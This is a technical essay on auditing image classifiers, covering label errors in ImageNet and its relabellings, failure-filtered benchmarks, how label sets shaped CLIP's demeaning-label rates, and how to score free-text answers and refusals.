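Relabelling a whole test set is expensive, so many evaluators check only the images on which the model and the label disagree. Vasudevan and colleagues had a panel of experts review all 676 apparent errors that one strong classifier made even under multi-label scoring. The panel overturned 298 of these or found them unclear, which left 378 confirmed errors to sort by type and severity. The review raised the model's multi-label accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. These figures imply a test set of roughly 18,300 images. The panel also overturned 47 of 100 errors sampled from ImageNetV2, a later test set built by the same method.

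A review of only the predictions that differ from their labels can hardly lower a model's score. If an image is wrongly labelled "pier" and the model also predicts "pier", nobody looks at the image again. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that they never reviewed predictions that matched a wrong label.

In an invented audit, a model must classify at least 93% of 1,000 pictures correctly, and 900 of its answers match the labels. Reviewers check the 100 mismatches and find that the model was right in 40 of them, which raises its accuracy to 94%, enough to pass. If they also checked the 900 matches, they would find 30 where the model and the label are both wrong, which would lower its accuracy to 91%, and it would fail.

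| What the reviewers check | Right answers out of 1,000 | Requirement of 93% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 900 | Fail |
| The 100 mismatches | 940 | Pass |
| All 1,000 pictures | 910 | Fail |

An auditor who can't check every match can check a random sample. If 6 of 200 sampled matches repeat a wrong label, about 27 of the 900 probably do, and the estimate for the whole set is 913 right answers. That is close enough to the full review's count for the auditor to reach the same verdict.

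### Old and new labels compared

Kisel and colleagues relabelled 31,250 validation images from 625 classes in early 2026, whether or not any model had got them wrong. They left out most wild animals because their annotators weren't experts. They call the new labels ReGT, and they scored 13 models against both sets. Six of them show the pattern:

| Model | Original labels | ReGT | Change in points | Right under both |
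|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 (multimodal) | 37.11% | 47.94% | +10.8 | 35.78% |
| Qwen3-VL (multimodal) | 68.74% | 76.68% | +7.9 | 65.87% |
| GPT-4o (multimodal) | 76.40% | 82.36% | +6.0 | 72.79% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version (matches images to text) | 84.14% | 87.12% | +3.0 | 79.61% |
| EfficientNetV2-XL (trained on ImageNet) | 85.28% | 86.53% | +1.3 | 80.07% |
| EVA-02 (trained on ImageNet) | 90.13% | 90.04% | −0.1 | 84.37% |

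The multimodal models gain most, and the classifiers trained on ImageNet gain least. EfficientNetV2-XL is ahead of SigLIP 2 on the original labels but behind it on the new ones.

EVA-02's total score barely changes between the two sets of labels because about 1,800 of its answers go from right to wrong and about 1,770 go from wrong to right. It is right under both sets on only 84.37% of the images.

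All 1,800 lost answers come from a group of 2,972 images in which the new annotators found at least one ImageNet class but not the one on the original label. EVA-02 therefore gave the wrong original label on about 61% of that group, which can't be luck with 1,000 classes to choose from. Some wrong labels are easy mistakes that a person and a model would both make. But the same calculation gives only about 38% for GPT-4o, so EVA-02 probably also learned some of the labellers' mix-ups from ImageNet's training images. Unchecked matches are therefore most dangerous for an auditor when the model was trained on data labelled in the same way as the test.

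### Pictures with no valid class

In 1,345 of the 31,250 images, or 4.3%, the annotators found nothing that belongs to any ImageNet class. Kisel and colleagues count every prediction on these images as correct, on the grounds that no meaningful label exists for them. Any answer at all therefore earns a point, and the choice is large enough to decide an audit. With a requirement of 90%, EVA-02 would fare as follows:

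| Treatment of the 1,345 images | EVA-02's accuracy | Requirement of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer counts as right | 90.0% | Pass |
| Left out | 89.6% | Fail |
| Every answer counts as wrong | 85.7% | Fail |

The rule can't change a ranking, because every model gets the same 1,345 points, but it raises weak models' scores more. For example, leaving the images out would lower PaliGemma 2's score from 47.9% to 45.6%.

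It also inflates the gains from relabelling, since a model gets these points automatically under the new labels but had to match a label to earn them under the old ones. This alone could account for up to 4.3 points of any model's gain. But most of the effect seems real. Volkov and colleagues, largely the same team, later left such images out and still found gains of 5.1 points for GPT-5.4 and 6.1 for Qwen3-VL, compared with 0.05 for EVA-02.

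An audit should leave out pictures that have no correct label in the model's vocabulary, because they can't provide evidence that the model is right. If the client cares how the system handles out-of-vocabulary objects, that needs a separate requirement and a separate score.

### Errors in the corrected labels

New labels can be wrong too. Kisel and colleagues had annotators recheck the images where the new ReGT label contradicted the original. The annotators saw both labels and the predictions of GPT-4o and SigLIP 2, without knowing the source of each. Where GPT-4o had disagreed with ReGT, they adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to the label about half the time. In about half of the disputed single-label images, the new label was completely wrong.

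The finished dataset, which Volkov and colleagues call ReImageNet, covers all 50,000 images. Seven trained annotators labelled the images in groups of related classes, with model predictions as optional suggestions, and are now checking their own labels a second time. The original label is wrong for 12% of the images: 8.3% show a different ImageNet class and 3.8% show none.

Even careful relabellings disagree with each other. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared ReImageNet with ReaL and found that they agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of the images. Most of that agreement is on labels that are plainly right. Of the 9,858 images where at least one relabelling contradicts the original label, both do so on only 3,008. An auditor who reports accuracy on "corrected labels" should therefore say which relabelling they used.

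Volkov and colleagues concede that model suggestions may have influenced their annotators. The risk is more serious in an audit, where the model suggesting corrections could be the one being audited. It's safer to take suggestions only from other models.

### Test sets made of failures

Researchers often build difficult test sets by running existing models over a large pool of pictures and keeping the ones that the models get wrong. ImageNet-A began as web photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. ImageNet-Hard consists of pictures that CLIP, a model that matches images to text, misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops. This filter is meant to find hard pictures, but it also keeps easy ones that are mislabelled, because a correct answer counts as a failure when the label is wrong.

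Guo measured this by applying such filters to ImageNet's validation images, where ReImageNet shows which labels are wrong. The effect follows from a short formula. Let π be the share of wrong labels in the whole pool, c the share of wrongly labelled images that survive the filter, and f the share of all images that survive. Then the share of wrong labels among the survivors is

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

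The share rises whenever the filter removes correctly labelled images faster than wrongly labelled ones. It did so at every level of strictness:

| Which images the filter keeps | Share kept | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 11.1% |
| Those that one ResNet-50 gets wrong | 24% | 28% |
| Those that at least 50 of 66 classifiers get wrong | 11% | 42% |
| Those that all 66 classifiers get wrong | 3.8% | 61% |

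(Guo's 11.1% is slightly below the 12% of Volkov and colleagues, mainly because Guo set aside images about which the annotators were unsure.)

For the strictest filter, the formula gives c = 0.61 × 0.038 / 0.111, so about 21% of the wrongly labelled images survived, compared with 1.6% of the correctly labelled ones. A wrongly labelled image was therefore about 13 times as likely to end up in the "hard" set. Using ReaL to decide which labels are wrong raises the share of wrong labels in that set from 61% to 69%, so the finding doesn't depend on one team's annotations.

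Only 11% of the surviving images were hard in the intended sense, meaning that each was a correctly labelled picture of a single object and none of the 66 classifiers named a class that was present. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so many of the models may have named a different one.

Guo also fitted a curve to these results. On this curve, the share of wrong labels rises by a factor of about 1.4 each time the share of survivors halves. The curve predicted the effect of filters built from other families of models to within 2.4 percentage points on average, but those tests used the same ImageNet pictures. On ImageNetV2, it predicted 46% wrong labels for the strictest filter, while human relabelling found 67%. An auditor can use the curve as a warning, but it is not a substitute for checking the labels.

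### ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-A

About half of ImageNet-Hard's 10,980 pictures come from ImageNet's validation set, so Guo could look up their true contents in ReImageNet. The benchmark accepts only wrong answers for 32% of these pictures. ImageNet-Hard's builders had removed 2,280 pictures with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were faulty. One volunteer, who saw no model output, judged 41% of the labels wrong for the pictures from other sources.

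ImageNet-A's labels were much more accurate. The volunteer found wrong labels on 10% of the pictures that were clear enough to judge (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%), which is no more than in ImageNet itself. The estimate is rough because 60 of the 200 sampled pictures were too unclear to judge.

The difference probably has two causes. First, ImageNet-A's filter let the models choose among only 200 classes. This removes many confusions with other classes, so fewer pictures pass the filter, but those that do are no more likely to be mislabelled. When Guo applied a similar filter to ImageNet's own pictures, 24% of those that passed had wrong labels, compared with the 60% predicted from the curve. Second, people then picked out clear pictures of single objects for ImageNet-A, a step Guo's reconstruction left out. This manual check probably explains much of the remaining gap between 24% and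 10%, although the two sets of pictures also differ.

### What correction does to the best score

A third of the labels in ImageNet-Hard are wrong. Whether the best model's score rises sharply once they are corrected depends on how the correction is done. Guo first kept the original label and added the correct classes to the accepted answers. On the pictures from ImageNet, the score of the best of 103 models rose from 62.5% to 70.5%.

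This method, like reviewing only the mismatches, can never change an answer marked right to wrong. Guo therefore also scored the model against only the classes that annotators had found in each picture. Of the answers previously marked wrong, 26% were now right, while 13% of those previously marked right were now wrong because they had matched labels for objects that weren't in the picture. The model's score rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

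The starting score is 64.3% here because strict scoring needs at least one correct class, so Guo dropped 697 pictures that had none. The model scored only 50.8% on those against the original labels. Dropping them raised its accuracy by 1.8 points before any label changed, and an earlier version of Guo's analysis mistakenly counted most of that gain as an effect of correction. An auditor who compares accuracy before and after correction has to use the same pictures both times.

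Wrong labels can change a study's conclusion even when the top score barely moves. Guo compared the accuracy of 22 image–text models on ImageNet-Hard with the accuracy predicted from their ordinary ImageNet results. The models scored 3.7 points below the prediction with the original labels and 2.1 points above it with corrected labels, so they went from appearing less robust than expected to slightly more robust. That reversal depends on the half of the images whose labels automated judges corrected. On the half that people corrected, the models stayed below the prediction, though the gap shrank from 12.5 points to 8.4.

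### Automated judges of labels

Checking labels by hand is slow, so Guo tested whether two multimodal models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, could do it. Each saw a picture with its label, class definitions and a few alternative names, and a label counted as wrong only if both models rejected it. On pictures that had survived a failure filter, 86% of the labels they both rejected were wrong. They missed many other wrong labels, and how many they missed depended heavily on the kind of picture.

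| Pictures | Share of wrong labels that the judges caught |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation, survivors of a filter | 68% |
| ImageNet validation, random | 47% |
| ImageNet-Hard, from ImageNet | 40% |
| ImageNet-Hard, other sources | 65% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% |

The last figure means one wrong label out of 14. For ImageNet-A and the other sources of ImageNet-Hard, the volunteer's answers served as the ground truth, although the volunteer missed 4 of 14 wrong labels in a control test.

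The judges had passed a test that Guo set beforehand, which required them to catch at least half of the wrong labels on filtered ImageNet pictures, but their ImageNet-A result was still unreliable. They marked 4% of its labels as wrong, and correcting for their known error rates on ImageNet lowered the estimate to between 0% and 3%. Volkov and colleagues had already estimated that at least 5.8% were wrong, using pictures on which two strong models agree with each other but not with the label. An auditor who uses automated judges therefore needs a sample of human-checked labels from the same kind of pictures as the audit, including the same tilts and distortions.

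Guo has not yet released the code or the results for each picture, so nobody else can check these numbers. The central finding is still easy to believe, because it follows from the formula if wrongly labelled pictures survive more often.

### Collecting hard tilted and distorted pictures

Generating thousands of tilted or blurred pictures and keeping only those that a model gets wrong can raise the share of wrong labels in a test. Suppose an auditor starts with 10,000 labelled photographs, 11% of them mislabelled, and tilts each one. The filter model's answer differs from the label on 20% of the 8,900 correctly labelled pictures and on 70% of the 1,100 mislabelled ones. The auditor therefore keeps 1,780 + 770 = 2,550 pictures, 30% of which have a wrong label. A flawless model would score about 70% on this test and fail a requirement of 80%.

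Any test set that reuses ImageNet's pictures also reuses its labels, and tilting or distorting a picture doesn't correct a wrong label. In ImageNet-Hard, 28.1% of the corrupted copies of ImageNet pictures have no correct accepted answer, not much less than the 33.5% of unaltered copies. ImageNet-C includes each picture at five strengths of every corruption, so one wrong label produces five wrong reference labels per corruption.

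Wrong reference labels can distort a measured loss of accuracy even without a filter. Suppose a photograph of a suspension bridge is labelled "pier". If a model answers "pier" for the clean photograph and "suspension bridge" for the blurred one, its correct answer is counted as an error caused by the blur. EVA-02 repeats wrong labels often enough to make this a concern, though none of these studies measured how often it happens under distortion.

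A failure filter also collects unusual pictures that nobody can recognise. Some of ImageNet-Hard comes from ObjectNet, a collection of household objects that people photographed in deliberately varied positions. The volunteer judged 66% of the ObjectNet labels wrong. Guo suspects that some of these labels are correct but the objects can't be recognised, because ObjectNet's photographers knew what they were photographing. Wrong labels and unrecognisable objects need different treatment, but the filter doesn't distinguish between them.

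Using rendered objects avoids part of the problem. Ollikka and colleagues also chose pictures on which a network had failed, but each picture came from a 3D model of a known object, so there were almost no wrong labels for this selection to pick up.

The auditor should check each photograph's labels against the clean, upright version before running any model, and only then tilt or blur the photograph. The admissible labels may need to be checked again afterwards, because if a photograph shows a bus and a traffic light, rotating it and trimming its corners can remove the traffic light.

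An auditor who already has a set of hard images can still check their labels. Guo took the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of 66 classifiers get wrong and kept only those that show the labelled class and nothing else, according to both ReImageNet and ReaL. This left 444 images. 36 other models averaged 22% accuracy on the unchecked set and 44% on the checked set. The checked images are still hard for these models, which average 79% on the full validation set, but an auditor who used the unchecked set would have reported half the accuracy.

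## The set of answers a model is allowed to give

Even with correct reference labels, the number of errors depends on which answers the model could choose from. Adding one label to the set can change the error rate considerably, even with the same model and photographs. A well-documented example comes from an audit in which a model gave demeaning labels to photographs of people.

### The CLIP audit of 2021

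CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, has no fixed label set. A developer types in any labels, and CLIP turns each label and the image into lists of numbers called encodings. It then picks the label whose encoding is most similar to the image's. For an image x and a label set C, the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c \in C} \; s(x, c), \qquad s(x,c) = \frac{f(x) \cdot g(c)}{\lVert f(x) \rVert \, \lVert g(c) \rVert}$$

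where f(x) is the encoding of the image, g(c) is the encoding of the label, and s is their cosine similarity, which is highest when the two encodings point in the same direction. Like other classifiers, CLIP always picks something.

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 10,000 portraits from FairFace, a collection of faces balanced by age, gender and race. They gave CLIP fourteen labels that combined FairFace's seven race categories with its two genders, then added seven more: "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". They wanted to know whether CLIP would give these demeaning labels to some groups more often than others.

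CLIP gave a non-human label to 4.9% of the portraits. The rate was 14.4% for people whom FairFace labels Black and below 8% for every other group. CLIP gave crime-related labels to 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women. Both kinds of label were most common for people under 20, so Radford and colleagues added the label "child" and reran the test.

| Age | Demeaning label, original label set | Demeaning label, with "child" added |
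|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| 40–49 | 18.5% | 18.2% |
| 50–59 | 19.1% | 18.6% |
| 60–69 | 16.2% | 15.5% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

The rate fell by almost nine tenths for the younger children and by half for teenagers. For adults it hardly changed.

### What such a rate measures

Let D be the set of demeaning labels and B the set of all the others. CLIP gives an image a demeaning label when the best match in D beats the best match in B, so the rate over N images is

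$$H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_{c \in D} s(x_i, c) \;>\; \max_{c \in B} s(x_i, c)\Big]$$

CLIP scores each label separately, so adding "child" to B can't change the score of "thief". An image's label changes only if "child" scores higher than every other label. The rate therefore couldn't rise, and the finding is how much it fell and for whom.

In the first test, the best harmless label available for a five-year-old girl was one for a woman of her race. That label describes a child poorly, so "thief" could more easily score higher. Suppose her portrait has a similarity of 0.24 to "thief", 0.23 to the label for a woman and 0.27 to "child" (invented numbers). Adding "child" to the list changes her label from "thief" to "child", but CLIP's association between her face and the word "thief" stays equally strong.

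A misclassification rate depends on both the model and the label set. If a client's product has a fixed label set, the auditor should test with that set, because a rate measured with a different one doesn't apply to the product. If customers can define their own classes, no single rate describes the product. The auditor can then test several label sets, including some with few harmless options, to see how bad the results could get.

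CLIP gave crime-related labels to 24.9% of the White portraits, more than for any other group, and to 16.4% of the Black ones. Weak competition from the other labels may also explain this odd result. In a separate test by Radford and colleagues, CLIP classified race correctly for only 58.3% of White portraits but for 91.3% of all the others. Perhaps captions on the web rarely mention that somebody is White, so labels containing that word match White faces poorly and crime-related labels score higher more often. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but it is a good reason not to treat 24.9% as a direct measure of how strongly CLIP associates White people with crime.

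### Later audits of CLIP

Berg and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, reran the test and got very different numbers.

| Group | Crime-related, 2021 | Crime-related, rerun | Non-human, 2021 | Non-human, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4% | 3.0% | 14.4% | 0.2% |
| White | 24.9% | 26.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 2.7% | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 4.8% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
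| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 8.8% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The rerun doesn't refute the original audit, because the tests differed. Berg and colleagues used a smaller version of CLIP and put "a photo of a" before every label. They couldn't tell whether the original audit had done so, because its description lacked that detail. When they left the phrase out, accuracy dropped significantly. An auditor who publishes a rate like this should therefore include the exact label wording and model version.

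Berg and colleagues also trained a short sequence of tokens, placed before the text, to reduce gender bias. This changed the encodings of the labels but not of the portraits. The crime-related rate for White people fell from 26.9% to 14.9%, but the non-human rate rose from 0.2% to 0.8%.

*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) uses a much harsher label set, with seven offensive labels and only one harmless label, "human being". OpenAI's CLIP associated nearly 87% of the portraits in the Chicago Face Database with the offensive labels. In the 2021 audit, the two kinds of demeaning label together made up roughly 18%. The two audits used different photographs, so the label set may not account for the whole gap, but including only one harmless label makes an offensive match more likely.

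The same study also shows that misclassifications depend on the model as well as the label set. It compared two CLIP models on the same faces and labels, one trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web and the other on 2 billion. The first labelled 21.2% of Black women's faces "criminal", and the second 41.3%. For Black men, the average softmax share of "criminal" was 0.22 with the first model and 0.65 with the second.

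The training data is probably part of the cause. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in the smaller of those two collections and found that men and people who appear Black or Middle Eastern were linked with crime-related content more often than expected. How often each gender appeared alongside certain words also predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in models trained on the collection. That figure doesn't cover race, so an auditor can't use it to work out how much of the "criminal" result comes from the data.

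Girrbach and colleagues also found that people often disagree about the race of a person in a photograph. Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.654, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They often disagreed about who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern. The 2021 audit reported crime-related rates of 24.9%, 10.8% and 19.7% for those three groups. Different annotators would have sorted some portraits differently, which could have changed these rates.

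Marks on an image can also change the result. In *What does CLIP know about a red circle?* (2023), the label set included positive labels such as "honest person", neutral ones such as "person", and criminal ones. Drawing a circle on the image significantly raised the share of people whom CLIP labelled as criminals. A likely reason is that suspects are often circled in news pictures. An auditor who circles a person to show the model whom to label may therefore cause the errors the audit is meant to detect.

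All these rates count only the top label, but some products show several. Radford and colleagues had CLIP label portraits of members of the US Congress from a list of 300 occupations, and kept every label with a probability above a cut-off. With a cut-off of 4%, the most probable labels for both genders included "lawmaker" and "legislator". When they lowered it to 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. An audit of a product that shows several labels should use that product's own cut-off.

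### Similar options and multiple choice

The similarity of the options can matter more than their number. Radford and colleagues had CLIP match each of 515 surveillance images to one of at least six captions, and it was right 91.8% of the time. They then added a caption that was nearly right, such as "parking lot with red car" for a white car. Accuracy fell to 51.1%, and CLIP chose the nearly right caption for 40.7% of the images, which accounts for the whole drop. By comparison, when CLIP named celebrities, increasing the options from 100 names to 1,000 lowered its accuracy from 59.2% to 43.3%, and increasing them to 2,000 lowered it by only about one more point.

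The same problem affects multiple-choice tests of multimodal models, which offer the reference label and a few wrong options. Kisel and colleagues gave four models 625 ImageNet pictures with four options each. Some wrong options were random, and others had names close in meaning to the reference label, as measured by the language model BERT. The hardest were classes that the classifier EVA-02 tends to confuse with the right one. The table shows accuracy on the original labels, both with these options and with the full list of 1,000 names.

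| Model | Random options | Similar names | Confusable classes | Full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 95.9% | 90.7% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 99.3% | 93.1% | 85.8% | 64.2% |
| InternVL3.5 | 99.6% | 92.7% | 83.7% | 63.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 99.3% | 88.6% | 79.9% | 42.6% |

Kisel and colleagues report that confusable options lower accuracy by 10 to 15%. In the table, replacing random options with confusable ones lowers accuracy by 9 points for GPT-4o and by up to 19 points for LLaVA-OneVision. Nearly all the differences between the models disappear when the options are random.

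Choosing wrong options by similar names is less reliable because things with similar names can look very different. For "lens cap", BERT suggested "swimming cap", "bottle cap" and "shower cap", which people are unlikely to mistake for a lens cap in a photograph.

With random options, a near-perfect multiple-choice score can also include many pictures on which the model chose a wrong label because no other option was better. According to the new annotators, 88 of the 625 pictures don't show the object on the original label. GPT-4o chose the original label on 99.62% of all the pictures, so it must have done so on at least 85 of those 88. For example, if a picture of a suspension bridge is labelled "pier" and the other options are "zebra", "teapot" and "violin", then "pier" is the sensible choice.

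Multiple choice makes sense for an audit mainly when the real system also chooses from a short list. Otherwise, the audit is easier than the system's real task.

### The full list and free text

If a model has the full list of 1,000 class names but gives a name that isn't on it, the evaluator can count the answer as wrong or map it to the nearest class name. In the free-text test, the evaluator prompts the model for the most specific name of the main object and maps every answer to the nearest class name.

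Kisel and colleagues tried all of these on 31,250 pictures. The accuracies are for the original labels.

| Model | Full list, off-list answers wrong | Full list, off-list answers mapped | Free text, mapped | Share of off-list answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.40% | 76.40% | 70.92% | 5.3% |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.14% | 64.31% | 59.23% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.86% | 66.74% | 68.74% | 10.5% |
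| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.40% | 52.66% | 62.00% | 26.8% |

GPT-4o leads LLaVA-OneVision by 32 points with the full list but by only 9 in free text. InternVL3.5 drops from second place to last. If the requirement were 60%, InternVL3.5 would pass with the full list and fail in free text, while LLaVA-OneVision would do the reverse. (None of these models is recent. Kisel and colleagues used GPT-4o instead of GPT-5 because of problems with OpenAI's interface.)

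LLaVA-OneVision's low score with the list seems partly due to the list itself. On a sample of 625 pictures, Kisel and colleagues asked the model for each class's number instead of its name. It never gave an off-list answer, but its accuracy fell from 42.6% to 7.7%. It could evidently recognise far more objects than it could look up in a long prompt, so restricting a model to the list doesn't guarantee a fairer score.

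An evaluator can also restrict the model to the listed names while it generates its answer, but Kisel and colleagues report that with 1,000 classes this takes 1,000 times as long as a direct answer.

Other pictures in the same request can influence an answer too. When Kisel and colleagues sent ten pictures from the same class together, the models often gave all ten the same label. GPT-4o's accuracy on the original labels rose from 75.8% with mixed groups to 86.0% with same-class groups, and Qwen3-VL's rose from 63.5% to 77.0%. An auditor who sends ten tilted versions of one bus together may therefore get one answer repeated ten times. It's safer to send each picture in its own request.

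### Matching free text to a class

The simplest way to score free text is string matching, which checks whether the class name appears in the answer. It misses synonyms and can accept wrong answers, such as "this is not a school bus" for a picture of a school bus. Earlier studies that used string matching found that models did worse in free text than when given a list. Kisel and colleagues attribute this to string matching, because two of their four models did better in free text when scored with a better matching method.

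String matching is particularly risky with models that write out their reasoning. He, Geng and Peng (2026), in *Fine-R1*, trained a model to name bird species, car models and other closely related classes by listing candidates, comparing them and then choosing one. Their training reward checked whether the response contained the right name. If an auditor applied that check to the full output, answers would be marked correct even when the model had listed the right bird and then rejected it, so the auditor should extract the final answer first.

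The same work shows how much the answer format can affect a comparison. Fine-R1's lead over Qwen2.5-VL-7B was 8.51% in multiple choice and 23.75% in free text. Analyses by He and colleagues suggest that training mainly improved the model's use of its knowledge of the classes, and changed that knowledge and the model's visual features very little. A list of options may help Qwen2.5-VL-7B use its knowledge without that training, which would explain the smaller lead in multiple choice.

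Embedding matching handles synonyms better. A text encoder turns the answer and every class name into lists of numbers, and the evaluator picks the class name with the highest cosine similarity to the answer. CLIP classifies images the same way, but with the image in place of the model's answer. According to Kisel and colleagues, Conti and colleagues (2025) found embedding matching the most effective way to map answers to classes.

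The choice of encoder makes a large difference, though. Qwen3-VL's free-text answers scored 57.7% on the original labels with an older encoder, Sentence-BERT. With the newer Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the same answers scored 68.7% when the evaluator put the class names into phrases such as "a photo of a …" and averaged the results, but only 59.3% without the phrases. Kisel and colleagues picked the encoder that gave each model its best free-text score, which is reasonable for finding out what a model can do. But an auditor should choose an encoder before seeing any results, because an 11-point difference can easily change the verdict.

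A third method is to have another language model judge whether the answer means the same as the reference label. A judge can handle negation and unusual wording, but it also makes errors. Its error rate can depend heavily on the pictures, as it did for Guo's automated judges of labels, so people should score a sample of the same answers as a check. A judge that only accepts or rejects answers also doesn't produce a class name, which the auditor needs in order to see which classes the model confuses.

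### Off-list answers

Many off-list answers aren't really misclassifications. Kisel and colleagues sorted the off-list answers that models gave when they had the full list. For GPT-4o, 35% were parts of a listed name, as "keyboard" is part of "computer keyboard". Another 3% were names from a different widely used version of the ImageNet list, and 6% were some form of "I don't know". They called the remaining 55% "wrong", but that group can include true answers that the list has no name for.

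Models also give off-list answers more often when the list has no right answer. GPT-4o did so on 4.0% of the pictures that show one ImageNet class and on 16.4% of those that show none. An off-list answer can therefore be a sign that the pictured object is not on the list. A model that calls a chinchilla "chinchilla" has not followed the prompt but has recognised the animal, and mapping the answer to "hamster" would hide that.

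Kisel and colleagues report that mapping gave a correct class for 44% of LLaVA-OneVision's off-list answers and 34% of GPT-4o's, scored against their new labels. These rates are inflated because they include pictures with no valid class, on which the researchers count every answer as correct. Without those pictures, the rates are 40% and 23%.

### Recording refusals and vague answers

Embedding matching always returns a class, even for answers that don't name one. If a model outputs "I don't know", some class name will still be the nearest. Matching will turn "vehicle" into a particular kind of vehicle, and the evaluator will score it as if the model had given that answer. Kisel and colleagues' free-text prompt suggests "blurry human silhouette" as an answer for an unclear picture, and the matching step would turn that into a class too.

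Suppose an auditor shows a model 200 pictures of overturned vehicles and requires 80% accuracy. The model names the right class 152 times, names a wrong class 18 times, answers "vehicle" 18 times, and refuses 12 times. In the last row of the table, embedding matching maps six of the "vehicle" answers and one of the refusals to the right class.

| Treatment of refusals and vague answers | Accuracy | Requirement of 80% |
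|---|---|---|
| Both count as wrong | 152 of 200, or 76.0% | Fail |
| Refusals left out, "vehicle" counts as wrong | 152 of 188, or 80.9% | Pass |
| "Vehicle" counts as right, refusals as wrong | 170 of 200, or 85.0% | Pass |
| Everything goes to the nearest class | 159 of 200, or 79.5% | Fail |

The first row is the best default when the requirement is about exact classes. Leaving refusals out rewards a model for refusing difficult pictures, just as a classifier can score higher by withholding its low-confidence answers. The requirement should specify before the test whether "vehicle" is an acceptable answer, since that depends on what the client needs. Mapping every answer to a class is the worst choice because it turns refusals into guesses the model never made.

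To keep these options open, the auditor should save the model's exact words and record what kind of answer it was before mapping anything:

| Answer to a picture of a school bus | Record as | Map to a class? |
|---|---|---|
| "School bus", or a clear synonym | Listed class | Yes |
| "Minibus" | Listed class, apparent error | Yes |
| "Vehicle" | True but too general | No |
| "Overturned yellow bus with children's backpacks" | Description | Yes, if a reviewer or a tested method finds one clear match |
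| "Traffic cone", where there is one but the list has no such class | True but off-list | No |
| "I can't tell" | Refusal | No |

The report can then give the share of each kind next to the accuracy, so a reader who prefers a different rule can recalculate the score.

Refusals hardly affected the results of Kisel and colleagues. GPT-4o refused to classify about 105 of 31,250 pictures, and no other model refused more than a handful. But most of the pictures were ordinary photographs, and the prompt required a class name. Models could refuse much more often when pictures are heavily blurred or distorted, especially if the prompt allows them to express doubt.

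A refusal should be scored differently in an audit for demeaning labels. CLIP can't refuse, so it has to rank "thief" and "suspicious person" against the other labels on the list. A multimodal model can reply that a face doesn't show whether somebody is a criminal. When every option is demeaning, that is the best available answer, and an auditor who records it as an error would give a better score to a model that picks a demeaning label.

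## Sorting errors by type

Once an auditor has checked the image, the label and the wording of the answer, the remaining mismatches are confirmed errors. Two models might have 20 confirmed errors each, but one confuses similar dog breeds while the other labels buses as parachutes. Sorting the errors by type shows this difference, but the choice of types and sorting rules can make the same model look better or worse.

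### Four types of error

The best-known set of error types comes from Vasudevan and colleagues, who reviewed the apparent errors of ViT-3B, a classifier with about 3 billion parameters and a top-1 accuracy of 89.5%. Their panel discarded nearly half of these errors and sorted the remaining 378 by type.

| Type | What happened | Example | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | The model confused two similar classes | A wall clock labelled "sundial" | 242 (64.0%) |
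| Fine-grained with an out-of-vocabulary object | The picture shows an object that has no class, and the model chose a similar class | A chinchilla labelled "hamster" | 54 (14.3%) |
| Spurious correlation | The predicted object isn't there, but things that often accompany it are | A desk with a mouse and monitor labelled "desktop computer" | 52 (13.8%) |
| Non-prototypical | The object is an unusual example of its class and resembles another class | An odd-looking stove labelled "hamper" | 30 (7.9%) |

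The third type is broader than its name suggests, because it also includes cases where the model seems to have been labelling something in the picture but predicted a class that neither looks like the reference label nor is close to it in meaning. So an auditor shouldn't assume that the background caused every error of this type.

Vasudevan and colleagues looked up the ten training images most similar to each picture to understand some of these errors. ViT-3B had labelled one hammer "shovel". The hammer stood upright outdoors, and all ten similar training images showed shovels standing upright outdoors. No other hammer in the validation set stood upright or was outdoors. An object's pose can therefore itself mislead a model, which matters for any audit of unusual poses.

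Which mistakes count as fine-grained errors depends on which classes the evaluator keeps separate. The panel merged weasels, polecats, black-footed ferrets and minks into one class, so confusing them doesn't count as an error. That's sensible for a general benchmark, since the original labels for these animals are unreliable. A client who monitors mink populations would need the classes kept separate, with labels from an expert.

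### How the panel settled disagreements

Of the 676 apparent errors, 221 were predictions that no earlier reviewers had judged. All five panel members reviewed each of these. They saw the image, the predicted class and its softmax probability, the accepted labels, and any labels that earlier reviewers had rejected. To decide what a class covers, they relied more on its other validation images than on its dictionary definition. For example, the class "bakery" includes pictures of a single cake.

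If the five panel members disagreed, they discussed the picture and the minority argued its case. They then decided by majority vote, with a tie counted as "unclear". Vasudevan and colleagues report that one member often found evidence that the others had missed and that changed the outcome. In one case, the panel checked the prediction "taxi" for a plain yellow car by identifying the city from a bridge in the background and then finding pictures of the same kind of taxi there.

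In a second round, the panel sorted the errors by type and severity. It looked at all the images again and overturned more of the apparent errors.

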